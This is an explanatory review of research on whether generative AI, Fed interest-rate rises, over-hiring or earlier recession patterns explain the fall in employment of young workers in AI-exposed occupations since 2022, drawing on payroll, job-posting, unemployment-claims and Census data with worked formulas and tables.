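| | ADP | Government survey | 95% range of the survey |
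|---|---|---|---|
| All sectors | −13.2 | −1.9 | −5.9 to +2.0 |
| Professional services, information and finance | −23.1 | −21.3 | −35.3 to −7.2 |
| Education, health and public administration | −7.4 | +24.5 | +10.4 to +38.6 |

For the country as a whole, the survey shows almost no gap by 2024. Part of the disagreement may come from a change in how the Census Bureau weights survey responses. The unweighted gap is −4.2, still much smaller than −13.2. These results don't support applying the 19% figure to the whole economy. But the two sources agree closely in professional services, information and finance, which include most software startups.

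The other main check is the Current Population Survey, the monthly household survey used to calculate the unemployment rate. It is up to date and representative, but in a typical month it includes only 23 to 48 software developers aged 22 to 25, so a few unusual answers can change the result.

In *Young workers’ employment drops in occupations with high AI exposure*, Atkinson and Yamco of the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas reduce this noise by averaging over twelve months. They find that the share of employed 20- to 24-year-olds working in the most exposed third of occupations fell from 16.4% in November 2022 to 15.5% in September 2025. Even if everyone missing from those jobs had become unemployed, the national unemployment rate would have risen by only 0.1 percentage points. The San Francisco Fed also lists the paper, so it is sometimes counted twice.

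As in the ADP data, fewer people entered exposed jobs, and layoffs did not rise. The drop in entry was largest among people who had been outside the workforce, such as students. Atkinson and Yamco point out that unemployment rates by occupation can't show this, because the survey classifies unemployed people by their last job. An unemployed computer science graduate who has only worked in a café is counted as a café worker.

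Meng and Chen's household survey figures also show a shortfall, of roughly 7% when calculated with the Stanford formula. That is well under half the 19%, although both studies cover about the same age group and run to mid-2026 or later.

### Exposure scores that rise as AI improves

Instead of using a fixed score from early 2023, Dominski, Boes and Lee (2026), in *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes*, score each occupation at four stages: before generative AI, with chatbots, with reasoning models and with agents. They split about 19,000 work tasks into nearly 100,000 smaller ones. Language models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google then judged how much time AI could save on each, whether it could finish the work alone, and whether a person would still have an advantage. The score of a task is

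exposure = (% of time saved + % AI can finish alone + (100 − % where people keep an advantage)) / 3

For example, if AI could save 60% of the time and do 40% of the work alone, and people keep an advantage in half of the work, the score is (60 + 40 + 50) / 3 = 50. The average score across occupations rises from 12 before generative AI to 45 with agents.

Dominski and colleagues then ask whether employment fell between the first half of 2023 and the first half of 2026 in occupations whose exposure scores rose more. They compare occupations whose staff had a similar mix of ages, education and other characteristics. Each extra 12 points of exposure, roughly the difference between the average office job and the average computer job, goes with about 8% fewer workers under 30. Total employment shows no significant change. The same comparison for the years before ChatGPT gives a decline of less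 than 1%, also not significant, which suggests that exposed occupations were not already losing young workers.

The 8% decline depends on the latest data. Comparing the fourth quarter of 2025 with the fourth quarter of 2022 gives a 3% decline, while comparing the first quarters of 2026 and 2023 gives 8%. Employers are unlikely to have changed that much in three months, and the survey is noisy. A second method, which uses every quarter since 2023, gives about 5%, which seems safer. Controlling for remote work leaves the decline between about 4 and 8 log points, but some of those estimates are too imprecise to rule out zero.

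Office and administrative jobs account for 42% of the decline, and customer service representatives alone account for about a quarter. Computer and mathematical occupations account for only 2%. The decline is concentrated among young people without a degree, for whom it is about 10 log points. For young graduates it is about 3 log points and not statistically significant.

This is compatible with the marked slowdown in coders' employment that Crane and Soto found, because they compared coders of all ages with coders' own rapid growth before ChatGPT. An occupation can grow much more slowly than it used to without doing worse than other occupations. Graduates aged 30 to 49 gained jobs in the occupations that became more exposed, so experienced coders may be doing better than coders overall.

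The results also help with the education problem in the ADP data. Dominski and colleagues control for the share of graduates from the start and still find a decline. It is largest among people who never went to college or didn't finish, a pattern that a fall in the quality of graduates would not produce.

Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, study graduates in the summer of 2026, when AI was much more widely used at work. They find that recent graduates' unemployment did not jump compared with earlier summers, and did not rise significantly relative to older graduates or young people without degrees. Including people who want a job but have stopped looking raises the rate by nearly two percentage points but doesn't change the conclusion. Graduates may be taking jobs they would once have turned down, which would not show up in the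 unemployment rate. Even so, the household survey provides little support for the widespread idea that AI has created a crisis specifically for new graduates.

### The Yale Budget Lab's measure of disruption

The Budget Lab at Yale, a policy research center, asks a broader question: is the mix of jobs in the economy changing unusually fast? According to Friedman, in *AI and jobs*, it uses a dissimilarity index based on the household survey. The standard version of this index is

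D = ½ × Σᵢ |share of occupation *i* now − its share at the start|

If an economy goes from 50% clerks, 30% drivers and 20% nurses to 45%, 30% and 25%, the index is ½ × (5 + 0 + 5) = 5, meaning that 5% of workers would have to change occupation to restore the old mix.

Yale Budget Lab's *Evaluating the Impact of AI on the Labor Market* (2025) finds that the mix of occupations has changed a little faster than in earlier periods of new technology, but that the change began before AI was widely used. It finds no link between exposure to AI and changes in employment or unemployment. *If AI is roiling the job market, the data isn't showing it* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that an update in early 2026 reached the same conclusion and also found that people from exposed jobs were not staying unemployed longer.

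These findings don't contradict the Stanford study, because the index is too broad to detect a gap like the one in the ADP data. Workers aged 22 to 25 are less than 10% of the ADP sample, and 57% of them were in the two most exposed fifths, so young workers in those fifths hold at most about 6% of all jobs. If 19% of those jobs disappeared, the index would rise by about one point. If older workers filled them instead, the index wouldn't change. Friedman adds that such measures miss changes in what people do within a job.

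The Yale analysis is good evidence against claims that AI has already transformed employment across the economy. It provides little evidence about a smaller effect on beginners, or about any single industry.

### What surviving employers can show about startups

The main ADP panel includes only firms that used ADP in every month from January 2021 to June 2026. This excludes a startup founded in 2022, as well as one that ran out of money in 2024, even for the months when it was still hiring. The panel contains very few firms with fewer than ten employees. Large employers also dominate the results, because a company with 10,000 employees counts as much as 250 startups with 40 employees each.

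Startups have even less weight in the within-firm estimates. The strict rules include a firm only if it has at least ten workers aged 22 to 25 every month. The looser rules require at least one young worker in each fifth of the AI exposure ranking, and a software startup is unlikely to employ a young person in a low-exposure job such as cleaning or warehouse labor.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues get similar results when they include firms that enter and leave the data. This is only weak evidence about startups, because most of these firms may just be changing payroll companies rather than opening or closing. Employment in this wider sample fell by 3.7% from November 2022 to June 2026, while US payroll employment grew by 3.1%.

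The researchers also say that young people's jobs may be moving to new, small businesses outside the sample. If a bank hired ten fewer junior analysts and ten startups hired one each, the ADP data would show only the loss. But the researchers cite early evidence that startups built around AI have smaller and more senior teams, so these startups may not be hiring many of the beginners that companies in the sample no longer hire.

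The panel's bias toward surviving firms helps test whether a funding shortage explains the weakness in young people's employment. Its firms lasted more than five years and grew about twice as fast as the national average, so most were presumably not running out of cash. If young people's jobs in exposed occupations have fallen behind even at these firms, a funding shortage is unlikely to be the main reason. That strengthens the case that something else, quite possibly AI, is reducing entry-level hiring at established companies.

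The ADP payroll data can't explain why a startup with six months of cash left laid off a third of its staff. Researchers would need to match payroll records to the date and size of each funding round, and they can't do this with the ADP data because the firms are anonymous. Carta tracks both funding rounds and headcount at startups, so its data may be better suited to the question.

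## When the decline began: job postings and unemployment claims

Payrolls shrink only gradually after a hiring freeze, so job postings and unemployment claims are better guides to when the decline in jobs exposed to AI began. Both suggest that it began before ChatGPT's release.

### Vacancies peaked in spring 2022

Iscenko and Curto Millet analyzed 238 million American job advertisements from September 2019 to August 2025, collected by the data company Lightcast. They used the same exposure scores as the Stanford payroll study. Advertisements for the most exposed fifth of occupations peaked in March and April 2022 and fell sharply for the rest of the year. The Fed began raising interest rates that March, and ChatGPT came out about seven months after the peak.

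Their employer, Google, sells AI and benefits if people blame the Fed for lost jobs. But the date of the peak doesn't depend on their judgment, and researchers without ties to Google also find an early decline. The Google researchers' explanation for the decline is more open to dispute.

They also argue that companies could not have adopted AI fast enough to cause the early decline. In the Stanford data, almost half of the decline in jobs for young software engineers and customer service workers had happened by June 2023. OpenAI first let companies build ChatGPT into their own software in March of that year and released a business version in August. In a Census Bureau survey at the end of 2023, fewer than 10% of large businesses planned to use AI to produce goods or services in the next six months. AI is therefore very unlikely to have taken over much of this work by mid-2023. Managers' expectations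 about AI could have affected hiring sooner, but not as early as April 2022.

*Do Job Postings Show Early Labor‑Market Effects of AI?* (2026), from the New York Fed's Liberty Street Economics blog, reaches a similar result with a different exposure score. The score, from Anthropic, takes account of whether people actually use AI for a task, and whether they hand the task over or only get help with it. By this measure, 40% of workers have no exposure. Job postings for the more exposed occupations fell relative to others, but the gap began to open before 2022, did not widen noticeably faster after ChatGPT's release, and has been stable since 2023.

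A gap that opened before 2022 is also hard to attribute to rising interest rates, because the Fed had not yet raised them. The gap may have opened because restaurants, warehouses and other employers with few exposed jobs advertised heavily as the economy reopened in 2021. That would have widened the gap even if no bank or software company had cut back.

Both studies also compare postings for junior and senior staff in exposed occupations. The two fell roughly in parallel, and Iscenko and Curto Millet find that junior postings stabilized sooner. If AI were replacing beginners, junior postings should have fallen further than senior ones, so this is good evidence that employers did not suddenly stop wanting beginners in particular. However, Lightcast infers seniority from job titles and descriptions, and an employer can advertise a junior post and then hire someone with experience.

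Job postings are also an imperfect guide to hiring. In early 2020, they fell more in exposed occupations than in others, which Iscenko and Curto Millet take as a sign that these occupations are sensitive to any slump. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues find in the payroll records that hiring fell less in the most exposed jobs during the pandemic. They also cite research by Wiles and Horton suggesting that AI leads employers to post more jobs they have little intention of filling. If that has happened more in exposed occupations, a stable gap in postings since 2023 could hide a growing gap in hiring.

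A 2026 study in the Federal Reserve Board's FEDS Notes series combines Lightcast job advertisements with Census Bureau data. According to the summary in the San Francisco Fed's *AI Adoption and Firms’ Job-Posting Behavior*, firms and industries that had adopted more AI did not reduce their total number of advertisements. The study doesn't separate advertisements by occupation, so a company that replaced ten advertisements for junior analysts with ten for electricians would show no change in its total.

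### How a hiring freeze shrinks the youngest group

Iscenko and Curto Millet argue that employment fell only among the young, even though junior and senior job advertisements fell together, because young workers get older and move out of that age group.

In their example, an occupation has 100 workers at every age from 22 to 65, and employers normally hire only 22-year-olds. For one year, employers hire nobody and lay nobody off. The group aged 22–25 loses the 100 people who turn 26 and gains no one, so it shrinks from 400 to 300. The group aged 26–30 loses the 100 people who turn 31 but gains the 100 who turn 26, so its size doesn't change. Total employment falls by only 2.3%, as the oldest workers retire, but employment of the youngest group falls by 25%, even though AI plays no part.

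Real hiring freezes are rarely so complete. The table extends the example to show how the youngest group would change if employers resumed normal hiring after a year, and if they instead hired 20% fewer beginners every year.

| Years since the change | One-year freeze, then normal hiring | 20% fewer beginners hired every year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −25% | −5% |
| 2 | −25% | −10% |
| 3 | −25% | −15% |
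| 4 | −25% | −20% |
| 5 | 0% | −20% |

After a one-year hiring freeze, the group recovers only when the class that employers did not hire turns 26 and leaves it. If hiring stays low, the group keeps shrinking for four years, even without further cuts in hiring. A stable gap in job advertisements can therefore produce a growing gap in employment.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the rate at which workers age out of the group has not changed much. They also find that employers cut hiring of young workers in exposed jobs below the level needed to keep their numbers steady. Many people in exposed jobs start work only after college, so a general hiring freeze could hurt their age group more, but the gap is similar in jobs that don't require a degree and among 18- to 21-year-olds. These are good answers to the claim that ageing alone explains the gap. But Iscenko and Curto Millet's argument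 depends only on hiring having fallen more in exposed jobs, for whatever reason, and the replies don't show that AI was the reason.

### Unemployment claims across the country

State unemployment offices report each month how many people are receiving benefits and what work they last did. Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues (2026), in *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT*, use these reports from January 2015 to October 2025 to estimate the risk of unemployment in 22 broad groups of occupations:

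risk = 4 × claimants / (4 × claimants + people employed)

If 100 people claim benefits in the survey week and 9,600 have jobs, the risk is 400 / (400 + 9,600) = 4%. Multiplying by four is meant to turn a weekly count into a monthly one. It probably overstates the risk, since many people claim week after week, but it should have little effect on the trend.

People in occupations highly exposed to AI normally have a much lower risk of unemployment than people in jobs such as construction. Frank and colleagues find that this advantage began to shrink in early 2022 and disappeared in some quarters of 2023–25. In the most exposed occupations, the risk started to rise months before ChatGPT's release and then leveled off. Several other exposure scores, including one based on people's use of Claude, show the same pattern.

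Their averages for some of the groups, in percent, show how much the choice of baseline matters:

| | 2015–19 | 2022 | 2023–25 | Change since 2022 | Change since 2015–19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer and mathematical | 3.8 | 2.4 | 4.6 | +87% | +19% |
| Architecture and engineering | 3.4 | 2.0 | 2.9 | +47% | −14% |
| Business and finance | 3.1 | 1.9 | 2.7 | +39% | −15% |
| Legal | 2.7 | 2.2 | 2.9 | +31% | +7% |
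| Office and administrative | 3.3 | 2.6 | 3.2 | +22% | −3% |
| Food preparation and serving | 2.7 | 2.2 | 2.5 | +9% | −9% |
| Construction | 11.8 | 8.4 | 8.8 | +5% | −25% |

Unemployment claims were unusually low in 2022, so almost every group looks worse compared with that year. Compared with 2015–19, most of the exposed groups in the table are doing no worse, but computer workers are clearly doing worse.

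The timing argument also fits computer workers less well. Their risk began rising before ChatGPT, but much of the rise must have come in 2023. If it had risen steadily to 4.6% by December 2022 and then leveled off, it would have had to start that year at about 0.3% to average 2.4%, which is implausibly low. The later rise doesn't make AI the likely cause, because technology layoffs peaked in January 2023 for other reasons.

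Frank and colleagues also search the data for sudden shifts without choosing dates in advance. They find one in April 2022 at every level of exposure. Only the three most exposed fifths have another, between April and June 2023. They associate this second shift with flat or falling risk, but it was probably upward, because their method looks for changes in the average level and the averages in the table are higher after 2022. The exact months are also unreliable, because the method required at least a year between shifts and several of the shifts it found are exactly a year apart.

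### Adding the Fed's rate

To see whether interest rates could explain the pattern, Frank and colleagues estimate models that have roughly this form:

log₁₀(risk) = a × exposure + b × rate + c × (exposure × rate) + d × (exposure × after ChatGPT) + other terms

If AI made exposed workers more likely to lose their jobs, *d* should be positive. Without the *c* term, which lets interest rates affect exposed occupations differently, *d* is 0.261 and highly significant. That would mean that, after ChatGPT's release, the risk rose by about 82% in a fully exposed occupation relative to an unexposed one (10^0.261 = 1.82). With the *c* term, *d* is −0.110 and no longer significant. A researcher who ignored interest rates would therefore attribute to AI a change that follows the Fed's rate just as well.

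In a simpler model without the ChatGPT terms, the estimated risk is 66% lower in a fully exposed occupation than in an unexposed one when the Fed's rate is zero. At a rate of 5%, it is only 19% lower.

This is a serious problem for anyone who treats ChatGPT's release as the start of an experiment, but it doesn't show that interest rates caused the decline. In the years the data cover, the Fed's rate was above 3% in only two months before ChatGPT's release, so the data contain almost no information about the effect of high rates without ChatGPT. Frank and colleagues acknowledge this and do not interpret their estimates as causal. Because there is only one national rate, its estimated effect could also include the effects of anything else that changed in 2022 and 2023, such as the end of over-hiring or the new tax rule.

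The claims data also group beginners with senior engineers under "computer and mathematical" jobs, so a loss among beginners could go unnoticed. The averages give every state the same weight, and California reported no claimants in these jobs in 48 of the 70 months from January 2020, so the state with the most startups hardly affects the result. In California, Washington and Alaska, the risk for computer workers did rise after ChatGPT's release, and Frank and colleagues accept that timing can't rule out AI as a cause there.

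People who have never had a job usually can't claim unemployment benefits. The Stanford payroll study finds that employers hired fewer young people, not that they laid more of them off. Unemployment claims could therefore stay flat even if AI had eliminated half of all entry-level jobs, so the two studies contradict each other less than their titles suggest.

### Graduates who never had a job to lose

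Frank and colleagues partly address this gap with data from millions of LinkedIn profiles. They compare each graduating class's share of the most exposed jobs started in a month with its share of all jobs started that month. If the class of 2022 accounts for 20% of all the jobs but only 18% of the most exposed ones, its share of exposed jobs is 10% lower than its share of all jobs.

The classes of 2021 and 2022 were further behind than earlier classes at the same stage, and their shortfalls began before ChatGPT's release. The class of 2021 fell short in its first few months, when interest rates were near zero and technology companies were hiring fast, so neither AI nor higher interest rates explain its early shortfall. Recent graduates also got less than their usual share of well-paid jobs, which suggests a broader problem than AI.

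A measurement error produced one result that seemed to support AI as the cause. Graduates who entered AI-exposed jobs in 2023 and 2024 appeared to have searched longer than their classmates, whereas in earlier classes such graduates had found work faster. The researchers had less time to observe the recent classes. When they counted only jobs that started within a year of graduation, the 2023 graduates who entered exposed jobs had again found work faster than their classmates.

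They also used course syllabi to measure how much of each graduate's education covered tasks that AI can help with. After ChatGPT's release, graduates with more of this coursework found jobs slightly sooner. This suggests that AI had not made their skills worthless, though stronger students may have chosen those courses. The LinkedIn data also leave out graduates who found no job within three years, the group that a collapse in entry-level hiring would hurt most.

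### Claims in California

California's records fill much of the gap in the national data. Hyman, von Wachter and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking AI-Related Job Loss Using Unemployment Insurance Claims Data in California*, count new and reopened claims for benefits through May 2026. They work at the California Policy Lab, a University of California research institute, in partnership with the state's employment department.

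Statewide data show no surge in unemployment claims from occupations highly exposed to AI. People from these occupations filed 27.8% of claims in 2017–19 and 30.3% in 2023–25, an increase that is not statistically significant.

Among people with a bachelor's degree, unemployment claims from occupations highly exposed to AI rose from about 13,000 a month in November 2022 to more than 22,000 in July 2023. In May 2026 they were still at about 16,000, 23% above the November 2022 level. Claims from graduates in less exposed occupations rose less. Some of the increase up to July 2023 is seasonal, and most of it came too early for AI to have replaced many people. Hyman and colleagues point out that the later figures are harder to explain by over-hiring in 2021. But high interest rates and the shortage of funding for startups outside AI also lasted into 2025 and 2026.

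The regional figures are more relevant to startups. In a region covering San Francisco, Silicon Valley and San Benito County, unemployment claims from highly exposed occupations rose by more than 50% after ChatGPT's release and stayed high compared with the rest of the state. However, the average exposure score of people filing claims there had begun to rise several months earlier.

In their technical appendix, Hyman and colleagues compare exposed workers in this region with exposed workers elsewhere in California. They consider this some of their strongest evidence because the two groups followed similar paths before November 2022, whereas the gap between more and less exposed graduates was already changing. But comparing regions does little to separate AI from a funding shortage. Silicon Valley has more venture-backed companies than anywhere else in the state, so a collapse in funding would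 also raise claims there more than in Fresno. The comparison also has only one figure per region per month, so the researchers can't calculate ordinary margins of error.

To check that claims data can detect layoffs linked to AI, Hyman and colleagues looked at six large employers that had publicly announced such layoffs. Claims from their former staff jumped from around 100 a week, and workers highly exposed to AI filed a disproportionate share. About 58% of those laid off claimed benefits within ten weeks. This shows that office workers file claims after mass layoffs, but layoffs at a technology company that ran out of money would produce much the same jump.

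Hyman and colleagues find that unemployment claims did not rise more among younger workers, many of whom haven't worked long enough to qualify for benefits. Their results add to the payroll study, which found no rise in separations, by showing that layoffs as well as weak hiring have affected exposed jobs in some places and for some workers.

### Why the gap kept growing

In one of their two main replies to the argument from timing, Brynjolfsson and colleagues say that the employment gap for young workers in jobs exposed to AI grew from 15% in July 2025 to 19% in June 2026, long after interest rates had peaked.

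The ageing example weakens this reply. If employers with exposed jobs began hiring 20% fewer beginners in April 2022 and kept hiring at that level, the gap measured from November 2022, as in the Stanford study, would reach about 14% in July 2025 and 18% in June 2026. These figures are close to the real ones, but the match is partly luck because the calculation ignores people who quit and people first hired at 24. It still shows that a gap can widen for four years after a single drop in hiring. However, Brynjolfsson and colleagues find that the hiring gap in the payroll records opened only after 2022, which fits a drop in April 2022 less well.

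They also reply that the decline was more than a return to normal after exposed jobs did unusually well early in the pandemic. By November 2022, young workers in exposed jobs were already back at about their pre-pandemic position relative to other young workers, and they have since fallen below it. This is a strong argument against over-hiring as the whole explanation, at least for the employers in the payroll data. It is a weaker argument against interest rates, which could have pushed hiring below its old level.

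Brynjolfsson and colleagues conceded in February 2026 that the earlier declines were probably due at least partly to factors other than AI, because the decline within firms became notable only in 2024. A start in 2024 fits AI as the cause much better than one in 2022, but the within-firm estimates are too unreliable to establish when the decline began.

### One cause can take over from another

ChatGPT can't have started a decline that began in spring 2022, before its release, but AI could still be a reason the decline continued. Suppose that in 2023 high rates and over-hiring reduce the hiring of beginners by 15%, and AI has no effect. By 2026, those causes reduce it by only 5%, but AI reduces it by another 10%. Hiring is down 15% in both years, so a chart would show a flat line even though AI is responsible for two-thirds of the later loss.

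The stable gap in job advertisements and the leveling off of unemployment risk after 2022 are therefore weaker evidence against an AI effect than they first appear. AI could still have been holding back exposed jobs if those jobs would otherwise have recovered. It is uncertain whether they would have, because the effects of over-hiring should mostly have faded by 2025 but interest rates were still high.

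AI may also have affected hiring without causing a sudden break. Frank and colleagues point out that AI models improved continuously before and after ChatGPT's release, so no single date separates a world without AI from one with it. Employers may also act on what they expect AI to do, though Frank and colleagues cite an experiment by Brüll, Mäurer and Rostam-Afschar that casts some doubt on this. Employers who saw evidence of what AI could do raised their estimates of how much office work it could automate, but did not change their hiring plans.

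Payroll data from the next year should help show when employers cut their hiring of beginners. If they cut it once, in spring 2022, and have kept it at the lower level, the employment gap should stop growing in the second half of 2026. If the gap keeps growing through 2027, employers must have cut hiring again more recently, when AI is a much more plausible reason. The Fed's rate increase in September 2026 will make even continued growth harder to interpret.

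## Studies of interest-rate shocks and earlier recessions

Frank and colleagues found that jobs exposed to AI lost their usual advantage in unemployment claims as the Fed's rate rose. But high rates and ChatGPT arrived within months of each other, so the claims can't show which mattered. Earlier decades are more useful, because the Fed raised rates many times before language models existed. If the jobs now exposed to AI suffered more than others each time, high rates could explain much of their decline since 2022. Otherwise, anyone who blames interest rates has to explain why 2022 was different.

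### How researchers isolate a rate increase

Researchers who study employment use monetary policy shocks rather than all rate changes, as Ma and Zimmermann do in their work on venture capital. Some measure how much market interest rates move in the half hour around a Fed announcement. Others build a statistical model of the economy and treat the part of the Fed's rate that the model can't explain as a shock.

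Zens, Böck and Zörner (2020), in *The heterogeneous impact of monetary policy on the US labor market*, use a model of this kind. It combines 146 economic indicators with the unemployment rates of 32 groups of occupations, from 1978 to early 2019. They identify shocks in two ways:

- **By timing.** They assume that the Fed reacts at once to output, prices and unemployment, but that these take at least a quarter to react to the Fed. A rate change that the current figures don't explain then counts as a shock.
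- **By direction.** They accept a rate increase as a shock only if overall unemployment rises, and output and prices fall, over the next six months.

The second method assumes that a shock raises total unemployment, but neither method assumes anything about which occupations are most affected. The two methods lead to similar conclusions.

### Who loses work when rates rise

After a rate increase, unemployment rises most among transport workers, such as truck drivers and freight handlers, and hardly at all in medical jobs. Truck drivers and nurses are both in the middle fifth of the AI exposure ranking in the Stanford payroll study, so jobs with similar exposure can respond very differently to interest rates.

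Zens and colleagues then ask what the most sensitive occupations have in common. The table shows how the peak rise in unemployment varies with four characteristics of the work, using shocks identified by timing:

| Characteristic | Coefficient | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Routine tasks (repetitive, standardized work) | 0.005 | 0.003 |
| Easy to offshore (no need to be on site or meet people) | 0.021 | 0.006 |
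| Manual tasks | 0.020 | 0.007 |
| Abstract tasks (solving complex problems) | −0.001 | 0.003 |

A positive coefficient means that unemployment rises more in occupations with more of that characteristic. The four indexes may use different scales, so it is safer to compare each coefficient with its standard error than with the others. The results for offshoring and manual work are strong, the result for routine tasks is weak, and abstract tasks show no clear relationship to the rise in unemployment. All four results come from only 32 data points, and some gain or lose statistical significance in other versions of the model.

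### Why both sides cite the same study

Iscenko and Curto Millet say that AI exposure and interest-rate sensitivity are "deeply correlated". They cite Zens and colleagues' conclusion that rate increases disproportionately affect workers whose tasks are easy to automate. But that conclusion is weaker than the study's other findings, and "easy to automate" there refers to routine tasks that a robot or conventional software could do, such as operating a machine. Language models can do some routine office work, but they can also draft contracts and write programs, which is closer to what the study counts as abstract work.

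The result for offshoring would support them better. Jobs that people can do from another country are mostly done on a computer, and many of those are exposed to AI. However, each coefficient in the table holds the other characteristics constant, and real jobs differ in several at once. Suppose a bookkeeper's job scores one point higher than a builder's on offshoring and two points lower on manual tasks. The difference in their sensitivity to interest rates is

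(1 × 0.021) − (2 × 0.020) = −0.019

The bookkeeper is less sensitive overall, even though being easy to offshore makes the job more sensitive.

In a February 2026 note, Brynjolfsson and colleagues compare Zens and colleagues' estimates of how sensitive occupations are to interest rates with the AI exposure scores from *GPTs are GPTs*. They find that occupations more exposed to AI tend to be less sensitive to interest rates. They also split occupations into a more and a less rate-sensitive half. In both halves, employment of young workers fell further than average in the occupations most exposed to AI.

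The overall relationship between AI exposure and interest-rate sensitivity is what matters here, because leaving out interest rates exaggerates AI's effect only if exposed jobs are more rate-sensitive as a whole, whatever the reason. Iscenko and Curto Millet also note that many exposed workers are in information, finance and professional services. They describe these sectors as among the most sensitive to the cost of capital, but they don't measure that sensitivity.

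Still, Zens and colleagues' data are poorly suited to testing whether sensitivity to interest rates explains the payroll study's results. Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge that the occupation groups are broad and that the estimates don't separate young workers from older ones. The roughly 600 occupations in the payroll study presumably share at most 32 different values for rate sensitivity, so it is less surprising that controlling for rate sensitivity hardly changed the results.

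A more serious problem is that Zens and colleagues measure unemployment, while the decline among young workers comes mainly from reduced hiring. If banks respond to a rate increase by hiring no graduates, those graduates aren't counted as unemployed bank workers because they never worked in banking, so banking looks insensitive to interest rates.

The effects of a rate increase may also depend on the period. The estimates predate 2020 and, as Brynjolfsson and colleagues note, mostly reflect industries that make goods. In 2022 higher rates helped end a venture capital boom, so they may have hurt office workers more than rate increases did in earlier decades.

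Zens and colleagues also find that unemployment takes three years or more to adjust fully to a rate shock. This weakens the argument that interest rates can't explain the gap because it kept widening after rates peaked. The Fed's last increase of that period came in July 2023, so some of its effect could have lasted into 2026, although the rate cuts that began in late 2024 should have started to offset it.

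### Young workers in exposed industries

Tucker measures employment and hiring directly, using the Census Bureau's Quarterly Workforce Indicators. These records cover nearly all private employers, including those that open or close, so they avoid the ADP panel's bias toward surviving firms.

Employment of 22- to 24-year-olds fell 12% in the most exposed fifth of industries, while it was stable in less exposed ones. A few sectors make up most of that fifth, but Tucker finds that higher exposure goes with weaker early-career employment in most parts of the economy.

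Hiring fell as soon as ChatGPT came out. By early 2025 the hiring *rate* had largely recovered, but only because employers had fewer young workers by then. If a company with 100 young employees hires 30 a year, its hiring rate is 30%. If it later has 80 and hires 24, the rate is again 30%, but it is hiring six fewer people a year.

To test whether these industries are unusually sensitive to interest rates, Tucker uses local projections, the method that Ma and Zimmermann applied to venture capital, with a separate regression for each number of quarters *h* after a shock. A simple version for comparing industries is

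change in employment over *h* quarters = αₕ + βₕ × shock + δₕ × (shock × exposure) + controls + error

Here βₕ is the effect of a rate shock on an industry with no AI exposure, and δₕ is the additional effect on an exposed one. If higher rates hurt exposed industries more, δₕ should be negative for employment. Tucker finds that exposed industries are not particularly sensitive to rate shocks on average in employment, hiring or separations. This agrees with the February note from Stanford and is better evidence because it includes hiring.

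Tucker then estimates how much of the recent decline came from rate shocks, with a method called historical decomposition. It multiplies each past shock by its estimated effect after the time that has passed since, and adds up the results:

contribution today = Σₕ (effect after *h* quarters × shock *h* quarters ago)

Suppose an unexpected interest-rate increase of one percentage point lowers young people's employment in exposed industries, relative to other industries, by 1% after four quarters and 2% after eight. If eight quarters ago the Fed raised rates by one point more than markets expected, and four quarters ago by half a point more, the combined effect today is (2 × 1) + (1 × 0.5) = 2.5%. If the actual employment gap is 10%, rate shocks account for a quarter of it.

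Tucker's estimate of *up to* a quarter comes from this method. It covers shocks through 2023 and the relative decline in early-career employment through mid-2025. The estimate could still be consistent with the finding that exposed industries are not especially sensitive to rates, because an average across all workers can hide a larger effect on young workers, and a difference too small to detect reliably for one shock can add up over a series of large ones.

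### What the one-quarter estimate measures

Rate shocks account for at most about a quarter of the 12% decline in young people's employment in exposed industries. For every 1,000 young people these industries would otherwise have employed, they now employ about 120 fewer, and rate shocks explain at most about 30 of those. It may be that few of the 30 were laid off, since most of the decline comes from people employers never hired. The estimate also covers only workers aged 22 to 24, so it doesn't show that the Fed caused a quarter of startup layoffs.

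The total effect of interest rates could be larger than a quarter, because the estimate doesn't include everything they did. Like Ma and Zimmermann's estimate, it leaves out the Fed's predictable response to inflation, which can still make an employer cancel a hiring plan. It also leaves out any shocks after 2023 and, because it measures a gap between industries, any effect that higher rates had on all of them equally.

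The remaining three-quarters or more includes any effect of AI, along with the effects of over-hiring, the tax change and anything else that hurt young workers in these industries, as well as errors in the estimates. Tucker discusses remote work and rising education levels as possible explanations, and finds some evidence that trends in exposed industries had already shifted around the start of the pandemic.

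AI is a serious candidate for explaining the fall in hiring. Tucker finds no evidence that rate shocks can explain how quickly hiring fell in the most exposed industries. When ChatGPT came out, backfill hiring (replacing people who leave) also dropped abruptly for young workers compared with older workers in the same industries. An employer that expects AI to do junior work would naturally stop filling junior jobs as they become vacant.

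The time AI saves could be enough to noticeably reduce the number of young employees. In surveys cited in *How Much Labour Displacement Do the Null Results on Generative AI Rule Out?* (Meng and Chen, 2026), workers report that AI saves them 1.4% to 2.2% of their working hours. Suppose a company has 100 employees, ten of them under 25, and AI saves 2% of everyone's time. If the company responds by leaving two junior posts empty, its total staff falls by 2%, but the number of employees under 25 falls by 20%.

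Those savings come from recent surveys, but hiring fell in the winter of 2022–23, when few employers had AI tools that could do a junior employee's work. Managers may have acted on what they expected of ChatGPT, but technology layoffs also peaked that winter for other reasons. An immediate drop in hiring is therefore weaker evidence of an AI effect than a drop that grew as the tools improved.

### The same gap after 2001 and 2008

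Meng and Chen use the same Census Bureau records to ask whether young workers in these industries also fell behind after earlier recessions. They keep the list of exposed industries fixed and compare employment in the year before each downturn with its level about three years later. The table sets the results, in log points for the same 21 states, beside their recent figures:

| | 2000 to early 2004 | 2007 to early 2011 | 2022 to late 2025 |
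|---|---|---|---|
| Ages 22–24, exposed industries | −10.8 | −25.9 | −14.3 |
| Ages 22–24, other industries | +6.2 | −9.0 | +8.2 |
| Ages 35–44, exposed industries | −6.8 | −7.7 | +2.3 |
| Ages 35–44, other industries | −6.5 | −10.1 | +6.9 |
| Triple difference | −16.8 | −19.3 | −17.8 |

The triple difference in the latest period is almost the same as in the 2001 and 2008 recessions, when AI can't have caused it. A gap of this size between young and older workers is therefore not in itself evidence that AI had an effect. The industries ranked as exposed to AI may be ones where beginners do badly in any slump. Both earlier recessions hit some of these industries, since the first followed the dot-com crash and the second came with a banking crisis.

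But similar gaps can have different causes. In both earlier periods, older workers in exposed industries lost jobs too. In the recent period, their employment rose slightly, though the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a small fall. Older workers in other industries did well, and there was no recession. An ordinary slump in demand should have put some older workers out of work, so it doesn't explain the recent pattern well.

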